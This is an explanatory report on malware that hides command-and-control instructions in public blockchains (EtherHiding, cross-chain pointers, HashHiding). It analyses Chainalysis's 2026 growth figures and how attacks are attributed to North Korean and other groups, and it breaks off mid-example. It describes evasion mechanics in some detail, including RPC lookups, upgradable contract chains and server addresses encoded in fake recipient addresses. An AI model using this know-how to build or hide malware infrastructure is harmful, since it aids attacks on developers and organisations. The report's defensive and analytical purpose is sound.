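# Iranian, North Korean and Russia-linked groups behind the 2026 rise in blockchain-assisted cyberattacks

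## How malware receives instructions through a public blockchain

In blockchain-assisted cyberattacks, attackers store instructions for malicious software (malware) on a public blockchain, and infected computers retrieve them. In September 2026, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported in *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026) that these attacks had risen roughly fivefold in a year, led by North Korean and Iranian state operators. Uko (2026), writing for Tom's Hardware in *Blockchain-assisted cyberattacks surge fivefold, driven by Iranian and North Korean state actors*, also named Russia-linked groups. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI is helping hackers hide malware instructions on blockchains*, attributed the rise to AI.

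A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, with a full copy on each of many computers. Bitcoin, the best known, mostly records payments. Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar network that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched in 2020, also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. A smart contract can hold data that its owner can update and anyone can read. Anyone who pays the fee can add an entry to a blockchain, and the entry need not have much to do with money. Schneier on Security's *Illegal Content and the Blockchain* (2021) lists some of what people had added to Bitcoin's blockchain, including a picture of Nelson Mandela, several prayers and leaked classified documents.

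Chainalysis uses the term "blockchain dead drop" for a blockchain entry that holds instructions for malware or a pointer to them. The name comes from espionage, where one agent leaves a package in an agreed spot for another to collect later, so the two never have to meet. EtherHiding, the best-known form, stores code or server addresses in smart contracts or transaction data.

### Why malware needs a server, and what happens when it loses one

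Malware on a victim's machine usually gets instructions from a command-and-control server, a computer run by the attacker, and sends stolen data back to it. *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026), an analysis for Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, describes the connection to this server as both the backbone of a campaign and its most fragile part.

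Malware built the older way is fragile because it carries a fixed domain name or IP address (the number that locates a machine on the internet), which an investigator finds by taking the program apart. The hosting company can then discard traffic to the machine, the registrar can suspend the domain, a court can order a seizure, and security firms can send their customers an updated blocklist. After that, the infected computers keep trying to contact an address that no longer responds. Researchers can also redirect those connections to a machine of their own, a technique called sinkholing, which lets them map the victims and warn them.

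Attackers have spent decades trying to get round this, and Raghuprasad describes the main attempts. Some malware generates hundreds or thousands of domain names on a schedule and tries each until it reaches one the attacker has registered, but defenders learned to work out the formula and predict the names. Other malware connected through large content-delivery networks, showing a reputable domain on the outside of an encrypted connection and naming the real destination inside, until the big providers began requiring the two to match. Another design has no central server, and the infected machines pass orders to one another.

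Malware that uses a dead drop carries the location of a page on somebody else's website, and that page gives the current address of the attackers' server. According to the cloud security firm Netskope, attackers used to put these addresses in Telegram profiles, on text-sharing sites and on the code-sharing site GitHub. The owners of those services can delete the pages. A public blockchain appeals to attackers mainly because it has no owner who can do this.

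### From infection to theft

The malware first reaches a machine by ordinary means that don't involve the blockchain, and the victim may never have owned any cryptocurrency. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) describes fake recruiters working for UNC5342, Google's label for a North Korea-linked group. They approach software developers, move the conversation to Telegram or Discord, and set a coding test whose files contain malicious code. Security researchers call this campaign Contagious Interview. In an intrusion investigated by The DFIR Report, a user ran an installer disguised as RAMMap, a Windows memory tool. Malware can also arrive in a software package. Sonatype's *Six npm Packages Use Ethereum Transactions to Retrieve Malicious Payloads* covers an August 2026 case on npm, a public registry of ready-made JavaScript code. Some of the packages also contained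 legitimate-looking features, so developers had little reason to be suspicious.

The first malware to arrive is usually a small program called a loader. It contains the location of a contract or wallet on the blockchain and a way to look it up. Keeping a full copy of a blockchain takes a lot of storage and time, so the loader sends its request to a remote procedure call (RPC) provider, a service that reads the blockchain for other devices. Legitimate wallet apps send the same kind of request to the same companies. The provider looks up the entry and sends back a string of characters.

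The loader then decodes the string. The result can be the address of a command-and-control server or program code, which the loader runs at once. In the North Korean case that Kojusner and colleagues analyzed, the first lookup, on BNB Smart Chain, returned a second downloader. That downloader then used Ethereum to retrieve a backdoor, a program that gives the attacker remote control.

The rest of the attack does not use the blockchain. The backdoor connects to an ordinary server, reports the computer's name, user and operating system, and waits for commands. Another component collects saved passwords, card details and cryptocurrency wallets, compresses them into a file, and uploads it to the attackers' server and a private Telegram chat. In The DFIR Report's case, the intruders copied data to a cloud service and then deployed ransomware. Chainalysis is concerned that a campaign using a blockchain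 can survive the loss of its domains and servers. The blockchain does not make these attacks more destructive, and Chainalysis does not claim that it does.

### Free to read, a dollar or so to change

The network charges a fee to change a blockchain because every computer that maintains it has to accept the change. Reading is free and adds no entry, since a single computer can answer from its own copy. Guardio Labs' *EtherHiding*, the report that gave the technique its name, points out that the read function on BNB Smart Chain existed so that developers could test a contract without real effects. Attackers use it for free lookups that leave no trace on the chain, so nobody can count victims from the blockchain alone. However, the RPC provider handles each request and can log it.

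To change the message, the attacker signs a transaction from a wallet and pays a fee. The blockchain permanently records the transaction, along with its time and the sender's address. Chainalysis measured the rise by counting malicious writes, which are entries that store or update malware instructions.

The fees for updating a contract are trivial. In 2023, Guardio Labs found updates costing between 2 and 60 US cents. Kojusner and colleagues counted more than 20 updates to one North Korean contract in its first four months, at an average of $1.37 each, or about $30 in total. Each update could redirect every infected machine without reinfecting it, because the machines pick up the new value at their next lookup.

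A contract on a blockchain can store data that its owner can change, even though the chain's record is permanent. Magee, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) explain in *New Group on the Block* that a contract's code never changes once it is on the chain. But the code can include a function that lets the owner's wallet replace a stored value, much as a fixed program can write to a database. The transactions that set the earlier values stay in the history, where anyone can look them up.

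By late 2024, the criminal group that Magee and colleagues studied, which Google calls UNC5142, was using three contracts in sequence. The loader on a hacked website contained the address of only the first, which gave the location of the second. The second held the code that examined the visitor's machine, and the third stored the web address of the next stage and the key to decrypt it. Honest developers use a similar arrangement to make their contracts upgradable. It let UNC5142 change the web address or key with one cheap transaction to the third contract, without editing the thousands of hacked pages.

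### Where the message sits

The earliest EtherHiding campaigns kept data in a smart contract's storage. The loader calls a function in the contract, which returns the value its owner last stored. This lets the attacker update the value without changing where the loader looks for it.

Attackers can also put the message in a transaction's data field. Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about ransomware, classes this as a separate technique, although Google and others count it as EtherHiding. An Ethereum transfer can include extra data, and a transfer on Solana, another blockchain, can include a memo. The malware looks up the transactions of a known wallet and reads the field, so the attacker doesn't need a contract. UNC5342 did this on Ethereum, sending its transactions to a "burn" address, where people dispose of unwanted coins. Kojusner and colleagues note that the destination didn't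 matter because the malware read only the attached data.

OpenSourceMalware's *NullReceiver's Blank Crypto Transfers Solves the Challenges of EtherHiding* described the newest variant in August 2026. The attacker sends an empty transfer to a made-up recipient address, and the malware reads the server's location from that address. The location fits easily because an Ethereum address has 20 bytes and an IP address with its port number needs only six. A defender who searches contracts and data fields for suspicious content will find nothing there.

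### From a Bitcoin botnet to Smargaft

The idea is older than EtherHiding. Schneier on Security discussed it in March 2021, after the content-delivery company Akamai reported a botnet (a network of infected machines controlled by one operator) that used Bitcoin's ledger to resist takedown.

EtherHiding grew out of a successful takedown. In the summer of 2023, a campaign that researchers call ClearFake was breaking into WordPress websites and showing visitors a fake browser update that stole passwords. ClearFake kept part of its code with the hosting company Cloudflare, and Cloudflare blocked the accounts. Guardio Labs traced what the attackers did next on BNB Smart Chain. The attackers created a contract there on 9 September 2023, stored the word "test" in it, and then began storing working code. They changed the domain in that code almost daily and had used at least 30 by the time Guardio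 published its findings in October.

A second case appeared within months. *Smargaft Harnesses EtherHiding for Stealthy C2 Hosting* (Alex.Turing and Acey9, 2024) described a botnet that floods websites with traffic, runs commands on infected machines and relays other people's connections. Alex.Turing and Acey9, who work at XLab, a laboratory of the Chinese security firm Qianxin, had not seen a botnet use the method before. Smargaft's author created a first contract on 15 September 2023, six days after ClearFake's, finished testing on 20 September and began using the system on 27 December. The tests came before Guardio's report, so the author cannot have learned the method from it. XLab thought the author was very probably Russian. Its timeline records a Russian comment in the first contract, which is some evidence of the author's language but no reason to suspect a government.

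Other attackers have since used the method on more blockchains. Netskope describes eight unrelated malware families that use it, some on Ethereum and closely related blockchains and others on Solana or TON. On TON, the malware gets a domain name from a smart contract.

### How hard these campaigns are to take down

The claim that this technique cannot be stopped is close to true of the blockchain entry but too strong for a whole campaign, which depends on much more than the entry. Chainalysis writes that the technique makes malware instructions "nearly impossible to seize or take down", a phrase repeated in one version of Udinmwen's headline. Guardio Labs went further in 2023, writing that there was no way to stop it. Alex.Turing and Acey9 called the access channels, the contract and the stored information all unblockable.

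Deleting the entry is not feasible. Schneier on Security explains that removing something from Bitcoin's record would require a fork, a split of the network into parallel versions with separate histories, and that legal coercion had never produced one. Binance could not switch off ClearFake's contract either, but it could label the contract as malicious on the public website where people inspect the chain. The label did not help the victims, who were reading a hacked WordPress page and did not know that a blockchain was involved.

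A machine needs a gateway to read the blockchain entry. A reader commenting on Krebs on Security's (2023) coverage of ClearFake argued that this was a weakness, because the gateway can refuse a browser's request. Kojusner and colleagues came to the same view two years later. Both groups that Google had studied, UNC5142 and UNC5342, reached the blockchain through centralised companies, which can block requests or suspend accounts. Attackers could avoid these companies by running their own full copy of the blockchain, but that is slow, expensive and easier to trace, and Google had not seen either group do it.

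Refusal has had mixed results in practice. When Google contacted providers, some acted quickly and several never responded. Attackers also plan for refusals. Smargaft's program carried the addresses of 14 RPC servers. ChainDrop, malware that spread through more than 440 npm packages in August 2026, tried three providers, according to Netskope, so losing one made no difference. A block therefore has to cover nearly every provider on the malware's list, and nobody can order that across companies and countries.

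The operators of a blockchain can try something similar. In October 2023, BNB Smart Chain told Krebs on Security that it had blacklisted every address associated with the ClearFake malware, developed a model to detect similar contracts, and was working to link the addresses, where possible, to exchanges' identity records for their customers. These measures do not seem to have hindered the attackers much. In June 2025, Google counted about 14,000 web pages carrying the group's code, and Magee and colleagues tracked the group on the same blockchain until that July.

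Companies can also watch their networks for the blockchain lookup itself. Raghuprasad advises defenders to rely less on lists of bad domains, watch for unusual outgoing requests in JSON-RPC, the format programs use to query a blockchain, and examine the memory of suspect machines. An office that doesn't deal in cryptocurrency can block the providers that answer these requests. Where cryptocurrency is in use, malware is harder to spot because it sends the same requests to the same providers as legitimate wallets. Detection.FYI's *Potential Etherhiding C2 via Blockchain Connection*, a published detection rule, therefore checks for both a connection to a known provider and a change to a script file on a Mac. Netskope suggests checking which program made the request. It treats requests from a browser or wallet as harmless, and requests from a tool such as Node, which runs JavaScript outside the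 browser, as proof of malware.

That test seems likely to miss some malware and flag some legitimate activity. It would have passed ClearFake's loader as harmless because the loader ran in the visitor's browser. It could also flag developers at cryptocurrency firms, whom Contagious Interview targets, because they use Node to query blockchains as part of their job.

Servers off the chain are still vulnerable to takedown. UNC5142 kept its fake error pages with Cloudflare and stored malware on GitHub and the file-sharing site MediaFire, all of which can remove material. Seizing a server still cuts off whatever depended on it, but only briefly, because the attacker can set up a replacement and publish its address to every infected machine with one transaction. Some attackers also keep separate channels open. *Ethereum стал тайником для управляющих серверов хакеров КНДР* (Antipov, 2026) describes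 a North Korea-linked campaign whose malware looked for its server in three ways at once, one of which used an address written into the program. Design mistakes can also leave a blockchain channel open to sinkholing. Elastic Security Labs found that defenders could sinkhole the channel used by PHANTOMPULSE, a remote-access program that takes its server address from transaction data.

Permanence also has a drawback for the attacker. Anyone who knows the contract or wallet can query it as the malware does and learn a new server's address as soon as the attacker publishes it. Defenders still need time to block that address, but they do not have to wait for a new malware sample to find it. The wallet is harder to change than the server because copies of the malware already in circulation look for that wallet. Antipov therefore treats the wallet as the main lasting indicator in the North Korean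 case.

Old blockchain entries also help investigators connect campaigns. Magee and colleagues compared two sets of contracts that delivered malware in parallel and found that their code was identical when they were created. The wallets behind both had received money from the same intermediary account, which had ties to the exchange OKX. On 18 February 2025, the attackers added money to one system's wallet and built the other system. Google judged it highly likely that one group ran both, but warned that a busy exchange's wallet is weak evidence on its own because so many customers' money passes through it. The link was simpler for the six npm packages of August 2026, which, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Six npm Packages Read C2 Addresses From Ethereum Wallet* reported, used the same wallet that OpenSourceMalware had already documented in two other packages.

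A shared wallet links pieces of malware to each other but does not identify who holds the key. Judging which group or state is behind an operation is called attribution, and investigators state how confident they are in it. OpenSourceMalware had attributed its two packages to Contagious Interview. The wallet match extends that suspicion to the other six, but the case for North Korea still depends on whatever evidence supported the first attribution.

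## What the September 2026 figures count

Chainalysis counted malicious writes for its report of 17 September 2026, though the headline described a 5.2-fold surge in "Blockchain-Assisted Cyberattacks". Chae (2026), in *체이널리시스, 북한·이란 악성코드 블록체인에 숨긴 “데드드롭” 440% 급증 경고*, an account on the South Korean news site Wikitree, gives the unrounded averages, which rose from 2.06 writes a day to 11.1.

Over a full year, 2.06 writes a day comes to about 750, and 11.1 a day to about 4,050. These numbers are small for a surge, and one busy attacker can shift the average. The figures therefore depend heavily on what Chainalysis counted as a write, where it looked, and how it attributed each one.

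### Each write is an edit

Claims Journal's *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes each case counted as malware instructions written into a transaction or a smart contract. Uko adds "phantom wallets" as another hiding place, probably meaning the made-up recipient addresses that OpenSourceMalware described in August.

Attackers update their instructions at very different rates. ClearFake's operators did so almost daily, and one attacker working at that rate would account for nearly half of Chainalysis's starting figure of 2.06 writes a day. The North Korean contract that Kojusner and colleagues followed changed only about once every six days. The rise of about nine writes a day could therefore come from nine new attackers who update daily, some 50 new contracts updated as often as the North Korean one, or the same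 attackers as before posting more often.

Chainalysis says it has identified more than 15 campaigns. If 15 were active at once, 11.1 writes a day would average about five a week for each, a believable rate for people who keep having to move their servers.

Some of the extra writes may result from better defence. When defenders take down a server, the attackers have to post a new address, so a week of successful takedowns can produce more writes than a quiet week. Backup channels also add to the count. According to Chae, UNC5342's malware looks for a pointer on the Tron blockchain and, if that fails, on another blockchain called Aptos. Both pointers lead to instructions on BNB Smart Chain, so to move those instructions the group would have to change two pointers instead of one.

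### How 420%, 440% and fivefold fit together

The published figures look inconsistent mainly because some are multiples and others are percentage rises. A number that grows to 5.2 times its original size has risen by 420%, because the increase excludes the original amount. The remaining differences come from rounding and different starting dates.

| Published comparison | Multiple | Rise |
|---|---|---|
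| Chainalysis, headline: year on year | 5.2 | 420% |
| Chainalysis, summary: since the launch of powerful Chinese open-source AI models | 5.4 | 440% |
| Chae: from 2.06 to 11.1 writes a day | 5.39 | 439% |
| Claims Journal: from two to 11 a day | 5.5 | 450% |

The bottom row comes from rounding the daily averages before dividing them. The unrounded averages give 439%, so they are almost certainly the source of the 440% in Chainalysis's summary.

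The 420% and 440% figures differ because they start from different points. Chae cites a cryptocurrency news site, BlockchainReporter, which gave 420% as the rise over the past year and 440% as the rise since the Chinese models came into use. If both comparisons end at 11.1 writes a day, the rate a year earlier was 11.1 divided by 5.2, or about 2.13, while the starting rate for the 440% figure was 2.06. Over three months, that difference amounts to about seven blockchain entries, so the data support nothing more precise than "roughly fivefold".

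The length of the period is less clear. Bloomberg's story in Claims Journal reports that the rise took place "in less than a year" and that the Chinese models launched in mid-2025. If they launched in July, Chainalysis published about 14 months later, so "less than a year" is accurate only if the data ended well before publication, perhaps at the end of June 2026. An end in June is plausible because the second quarter of 2026 is the latest for which Chae reports a state share, but neither account gives an end date.

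Two averages also cannot show when the increase happened. They could be the same whether the count jumped in one month or rose steadily throughout the period. This matters for any explanation tied to a particular date, including the one about AI models.

### Where Chainalysis looked

According to Chae, Chainalysis tracks dead drops on five major blockchains and in more than ten named malware families. The campaigns in Chae's article use five blockchains (Bitcoin, BNB Smart Chain, Polygon, Tron and Aptos), but Chae does not say these are the five that Chainalysis tracks, and also mentions Ethereum. Udinmwen names only Bitcoin, BNB Chain and Polygon.

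Whichever five blockchains the count covers, it leaves out at least three with known cases, because researchers have documented dead drops on Ethereum, Solana and TON as well as on the five in Chae's article. Raghuprasad, writing two months after Chainalysis, lists Solana memos among the attackers' regular hiding places. The figure of 11.1 a day is therefore too low as a total for all blockchains. The growth rate could be too low or too high, depending on whether attackers were moving towards the uncounted blockchains or away from them.

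Chainalysis's summary, the Bloomberg story and Chae's article do not explain how the firm found the campaigns it counted. None of them lists the campaigns with the number of writes in each, or gives the dates the average covers, the rule for classifying an entry as malicious, or the level of confidence in the attributions. Chae writes that Chainalysis recommends defenders track the operators' wallets, the contracts that hold the pointers, the flow of money between them and the history of updates. The firm probably built its count in much the same way, starting with wallets and contracts that malware analysts had already identified and then tracing others connected to them.

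If Chainalysis published the addresses, anyone could quickly repeat the count. One reason to want that check is that Chainalysis sells blockchain intelligence, and it argues in its report that ordinary security products can miss this activity and that blockchain intelligence can help close the gap.

A count built outwards from known wallets also grows as investigators learn of more wallets. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the firm's estimate of illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 to $46.1 billion, from the $24.2 billion it had published a year earlier, and told readers to expect its newer totals to rise as well. Much of the increase came from organisations that provide laundering and other services to criminals, such as vendors on Huione. These are dollar totals for a much broader category of crime, but they depend on detection in the same way.

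The dead-drop figures could overstate or understate the rise. Once investigators know a wallet, they can add everything it ever wrote, so late discovery does not by itself distort the trend. But they would miss early campaigns that ended before anyone was looking for them. If Chainalysis had found only half of the early writes and all of the later ones, the true starting rate would be about 4.1 a day, and the rise about 170%. On the other hand, investigators have had the least time to discover the newest campaigns, so the later rate could be too low and the true rise larger than 440%. Interest in the technique grew after Google wrote about North Korea's use of it in October 2025, which probably inflated the trend somewhat. Missed early campaigns could explain the whole fivefold increase only if there were many of them.

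### Writes, victims and losses

Lookups leave no trace on the blockchain, so eleven writes a day could be reaching a few machines or many. A single transaction could change what UNC5142 delivered through about 14,000 hacked web pages, but ClearFake's first entry was the word "test" and can't have harmed anyone.

Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, told Bloomberg that the firm had not tracked how many attacks succeeded or how much money victims lost. The count of writes does not measure the number of attacks, which could have risen by much less than fivefold, or by more.

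News coverage tends to lose this distinction. Udinmwen's longer headline attributes a 440% rise in "these attacks" to AI models, and the Claims Journal headline presents the figure as a surge in hackers, although nobody had counted hackers. International Business Times' *Hackers Are Hiding More Malware Instructions On Blockchains* (2026) is closer to the data, reporting a rise from about two writes a day to more than 11. Even the neutral word "cases", which Bloomberg used for the daily averages, could make a reader think there were 11 break-ins a day.

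Bloomberg's story also reports that TRM Labs, another blockchain intelligence firm, counted 207 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, up roughly 150%. These are incidents with victims, but the story does not connect any of them to a dead drop, so TRM's figure can't be used to count blockchain-assisted attacks.

A count of malicious items can be very different from a count of victims. *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an analysis by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that 12 of 405 malware samples with some link to AI, or about 3%, had reached computers in real use. A blockchain write is better evidence of a working operation than a malware sample is, because someone has paid to post it and usually has malware ready to read it. Still, nobody has published a comparable percentage for dead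 drops.

### How much of the rise came from states

Chainalysis writes in its summary that state actors "now represent the majority" of dead-drop activity. According to Chae, as of the second quarter of 2026, groups linked to North Korea and Iran accounted for about two-thirds of the newly observed activity each quarter, and state-linked groups accounted for about half of all the activity Chainalysis had tracked. The state share was negligible at the start of 2024.

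Chainalysis goes further in its headline, describing North Korea and Iran as "leading" the surge. That could mean that they make most of the writes today or that their writes have grown faster than everyone else's. Whether they grew faster depends heavily on their share in mid-2025, when the count began to rise, and none of these accounts gives that share.

If states made two-thirds of the writes in mid-2025 and in every quarter afterwards, their writes would have risen from about 1.4 a day to 7.4, and criminals' writes from about 0.7 to 3.7. Both would have grown 5.4 times. States would have made most of the additional writes because they had made most of the earlier ones, and whatever caused the surge would have affected criminals just as strongly.

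If states made almost no writes in mid-2025, criminal writes would have risen from 2.06 a day to 3.7, or about 80%, and state writes from almost none to 7.4 a day. States would then account for more than four-fifths of the increase.

The limited dated evidence suggests that states' share of the writes was still growing. Google traces criminal use of EtherHiding to September 2023 but has tracked UNC5342's use of it only since February 2025, so that group had a few months at most to build up its activity before the surge began. Chae's two percentages also suggest growth. Chae puts states' share of the total at about half, but it would be two-thirds if they had made two-thirds of the writes in every quarter since early 2024.

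A rough calculation shows that states would have made about half of all the writes if they started late. If they made none in the 18 months from January 2024 to June 2025, when the count averaged 2.06 a day, and then two-thirds of the writes for a year at 11.1 a day, the first period would contribute about 1,130 writes and the second about 4,050. States would have made about 2,700 of the 5,180 total, or 52%. These assumptions are crude, since UNC5342 was active before July 2025 and the 11.1 average may cover only the latest months. But the published numbers are compatible with states having driven most of the increase.

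However, the two percentages could also differ because some writes are unattributed. A breakdown by actor covers only attributed writes. If Chainalysis could name an actor for three-quarters of all writes, and states were behind two-thirds of those, writes attributed to states would be half of the total. The difference between two-thirds and a half would then not be evidence of growth. Chae does not say whether the two percentages share a denominator.

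Attribution is also probably more complete for some kinds of attacker than for others. Google and other large security companies have spent years tracking North Korean groups and publishing what they find, but they may never name a small criminal operation that updates one contract now and then. That would inflate the state-linked share of attributed writes. So would more frequent updates by state-linked groups, because a group that changes its server every day counts for more than one that changes it monthly, even if the second infects more people.

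The headline names North Korea and Iran together, and the accounts do not give a separate percentage for each, so Iran could be responsible for a third of the state writes or for a few dozen of them. Chainalysis's summary describes operators from both countries as "among those developing" distinct techniques, which is a more cautious claim than saying that each led a fivefold rise. The figures support the claim about a fivefold rise only for the two countries combined.

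### Russia in the Tom's Hardware headline

Uko's headline of 29 September attributes the surge to Iranian and North Korean state actors and "Russia-linked groups", but Chainalysis's own headline and summary don't mention Russia. The Russian link probably comes from a part of the Chainalysis report that Chae describes, about Russian-speaking criminals who rent out malware and use smart contracts on Polygon to direct it. One wallet manages several of these contracts, with separate ones for different customers or campaigns.

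Chae calls these groups criminal, identifies them by language, and does not connect them to the Russian government. Uko's headline does not call them state actors either, and the line beneath it refers to "state-linked and criminal groups". But a reader who skims could easily conclude that three governments are behind the attacks.

If Chainalysis classed the Polygon operators as criminals, the operators' writes fall in the roughly one-third of new activity that did not come from North Korea or Iran. Chae gives no figure for their share of that third. It may have been large, since an operator with many customers has many contracts to update, but no published figure supports the idea that Russia-linked groups drove the rise.

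## North Korean campaigns: evidence from malware and blockchain records

UNC5342 was the first state-backed group that Google saw using EtherHiding. Kojusner and colleagues traced this use to February 2025 and published their findings that October. According to Chae, Chainalysis also singled out UNC5342 in its September 2026 report. Researchers have published enough of the group's malware and wallet records to check part of what Chainalysis reported and to see how well a count of writes measures one group's activity.

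### From a job offer to a backdoor

The group's fake recruiters use false profiles on LinkedIn and job boards, often posing as staff of well-known technology or cryptocurrency companies. Sometimes they invent the employer as well. Kojusner and colleagues give BlockNovas, Angeloper Agency and SoftGlide as examples of invented companies, which had their own websites and social media accounts. Developers are good targets because technical interviews normally involve running unfamiliar code, and their computers often store credentials for an employer's systems.

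Some candidates get a video interview instead of a coding test. They see a fake error message and download the malware, which is presented as a fix.

Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interview lure to spread malware* describes a similar scheme in which the test project includes a settings file for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The file makes the editor start the malware automatically. Once the attackers have remote access, they add hidden code to the victim's projects and rewrite the change history to conceal it. A colleague who later downloads one of those projects can become a victim without hearing from a recruiter.

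In the infections Google studied, the first downloader often came in an npm package. The second downloader, which Google calls JADESNOW, fetched a JavaScript backdoor called InvisibleFerret. The group also has a more persistent Python version of the backdoor for the most valuable targets. The malware often works on Windows, macOS and Linux.

Kojusner and colleagues thought it unusual for one group to use two blockchains, and suggested that separate North Korean teams might be running different parts of the operation. Cost could be another reason, since fees are lower on BNB Smart Chain than on Ethereum. The attackers could make JADESNOW fetch its next stage from BNB Smart Chain instead of Ethereum with one transaction.

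Google also linked the BNB Smart Chain contract to a June 2025 attack on React Native Aria and GlueStack, two sets of npm packages for building apps. That attack exposed developers who used the packages, whether or not they were looking for a job.

The Google report identifies UNC5342 as North Korean but does not explain the evidence in detail. "UNC" stands for "uncategorised", Google's prefix for a cluster of activity it has not merged into a named group. Other security companies track what seems to be the same group under their own names. Briefly's *North Korean Hackers Use EtherHiding to Hide Malware Inside Blockchain Smart Contracts* lists several, including Famous Chollima (CrowdStrike), DeceptiveDevelopment (ESET) and DEV#POPPER (Securonix). Their agreement is some evidence for the attribution, but it is weaker than the same number of independent findings would be because these companies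 read and build on each other's work.

### The route through Tron, Aptos and BNB Smart Chain

On 20 October 2025, four days after Google's report, Ransom-ISAC published the first part of another investigation. It began in September, when the blockchain analysis firm Crystal Intelligence asked for help investigating an attempted theft of cryptocurrency and data. The attackers had used a private GitHub project containing malicious code. The investigators named the technique Cross-Chain TxDataHiding, or XCTDH, because it hides malware in transaction data and spreads the parts over several blockchains.

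Chainalysis later described this route through Tron, with Aptos as a backup. Each pointer is the ID of a BNB Smart Chain transaction. The loader retrieves that transaction, decrypts the JavaScript in its data field and runs it.

The pointers are necessary because nobody can edit a past transaction. To update code stored in transaction data, an attacker has to post the new code in a new transaction and then point the malware to it. *Omnistealer malware campaign targets developers through GitHub* (Çıtak, 2026) notes that Tron and Aptos are cheap places to do this.

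According to Chae, Chainalysis told defenders that stopping this operation would require acting on all three blockchains at once. That seems too pessimistic in the short term, because both pointers lead to BNB Smart Chain, and an organisation that blocked lookups there would stop the current route. The attackers could then move their code to another blockchain and post new pointers, if the loader could read the new location, so a lasting fix would also have to cover the pointers.

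### One wallet behind both campaigns

Chainalysis attributes the Tron and Aptos route to UNC5342. In December 2025, Ransom-ISAC had more cautiously described XCTDH as a "potentially attributed" North Korean campaign. Chae reports the Chainalysis attribution without the reasoning behind it, but the addresses that Google and Ransom-ISAC published are enough to test it.

Ransom-ISAC and Crystal Intelligence started with two Tron wallets that the malware looked up. One other wallet had paid the transaction fees for both, and its history led to a third wallet full of pointers to transactions on other blockchains. In all, the investigators found 52 such pointers, and every one related to a single BNB Smart Chain address. In Google's report, the same address owns the UNC5342 contract that delivered JADESNOW, and that contract also appears in the Ransom-ISAC and Crystal Intelligence report.

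Sharing a wallet is much better evidence of a link than sharing code or using a similar technique. Every transaction must be signed with the wallet's private key, so whoever posted the XCTDH code could also update UNC5342's contract.

A pointer is weaker evidence, because anyone can record on Tron the identifier of someone else's transaction. A second group could in theory have pointed its malware at UNC5342's code. This is unlikely because Ransom-ISAC found that one wallet had funded the BNB Smart Chain address and had also sent money, through a service that moves funds between blockchains, to the Tron wallet that paid the pointers' fees.

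The link between XCTDH and UNC5342 is therefore strong, and anyone could have checked it nine months before Chainalysis published. Malpedia, a public malware catalogue run by Germany's Fraunhofer FKIE research institute, files the Ransom-ISAC reports under JADESNOW. But a shared key does not show that the same people conducted the interviews. If Google is right that separate teams may be involved, one team could be managing the blockchain entries for several others.

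The wallet records also suggest that UNC5342 changed its method around the time Chainalysis's comparison begins. Google counted more than 20 updates to the contract in its first four months, to about June 2025. By December, Ransom-ISAC found only 23 transactions involving the contract since its creation, so the group had almost stopped using it after that. Most of the activity in the Tron pointer wallets began in early June. Each code change now took two or three transactions instead of one contract update. Part of the rise in writes since mid-2025 could therefore come from this redesign rather than from more attacks.

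### From the wallet to North Korea

Connecting the wallet to a government takes other evidence. Crystal Intelligence argues that technical traces on a blockchain show what happened but not who did it, and that following the money can help identify who was responsible. Investigators usually follow stolen funds forward from a theft. Here they worked backwards from the wallets that posted malware to look for where the money for the fees came from.

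The results are suggestive but less exact than the match between the two wallets. Some money passed through a wallet whose later transfers eventually reached addresses connected with known North Korean thefts. Ransom-ISAC does not say how many transfers lay between that wallet and those addresses, and a long chain can pass through unconnected people. Another address had dealings with Huione, Xinbi Guarantee and BlackU, which the investigators describe as hubs for North Korean funds. Huione also served many other criminals, so dealing with it is weak evidence that the address's owner was North Korean.

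Ransom-ISAC's sources also reported that someone had reached one of the wallets from an internet address in Vladivostok, in Russia's far east. The address belongs to TransTeleCom, a Russian telecommunications company that has connected North Korea to the internet since 2017. The user could well have been North Korean, but could also have been a Russian customer of the company. The investigators thought North Koreans might be working from Russia or through Russian connections, and did not treat the address as evidence of Russian involvement in the attacks.

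Some of the funding dated from 2021 and had sat unused for years, which Ransom-ISAC suspected was a deliberate attempt to hide who owned the wallets. Tracing was easier because the attackers had not used a mixing service, which pools many people's cryptocurrency to conceal where each payment came from. BSidesLuxembourg's *XCTDH Cross-Chain Transaction Data Hiding* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk about the campaign, nevertheless calls the infrastructure "virtually untraceable".

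Together with the fake interviews and the malware, these findings make North Korean involvement clearly the most likely explanation. Companies can still express more confidence than the evidence supports. eSentire's *North Korean APT Malware Analysis* (2026) describes an infection that the security company found in February 2026 at a customer in the energy, utilities and waste industry. eSentire attributed the malware to a North Korean state group with high confidence because the methods matched those in similar campaigns, citing Ransom-ISAC's XCTDH report as an example. The malware, DEV#POPPER, is the same remote-access program that Ransom-ISAC described, so the match with XCTDH is good. But where eSentire relies on Ransom-ISAC for the link to North Korea, its case can be no stronger than Ransom-ISAC's.

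In *UAT-12643*, Raghuprasad (2026) of Cisco's Talos group linked a set of attackers to North Korea with only low confidence. The attackers kept encrypted server addresses in Solana memos and used a remote-access program called Overlord. Researchers had previously reported this use of memos in activity by Lazarus, a North Korean group, and Overlord in a campaign that was probably North Korean, but other attackers use both as well.

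Even distinctive malware can point to the wrong group. Malpedia lists EtherRAT, which finds its server through Ethereum, among the malware UNC5342 has used. The DFIR Report found a variant of EtherRAT in the April 2026 intrusion that ended in ransomware. The ransomware attackers could have copied the program, bought it or had some connection with North Korea, and the program alone is not enough to tell which.

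### How a recipient address spells out a server

By the summer of 2026, the XCTDH operators had added a fourth blockchain. Ransom-ISAC reported in September that the malware was also finding its server through Ethereum transfers to made-up recipients, and named the method HashHiding. OpenSourceMalware had named essentially the same technique NullReceiver in August. According to Antipov, the first HashHiding signal dates from 23 June, well before either report.

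An Ethereum address is 20 bytes long and is normally written as 40 hexadecimal (base-16) characters, two per byte, with the letters a to f standing for 10 to 15. In HashHiding, the first four bytes give an IP address and the next two give a port, the number that identifies a service on that machine.

Suppose an invented recipient address begins with cb00712a01bb. The malware would decode those twelve characters like this:

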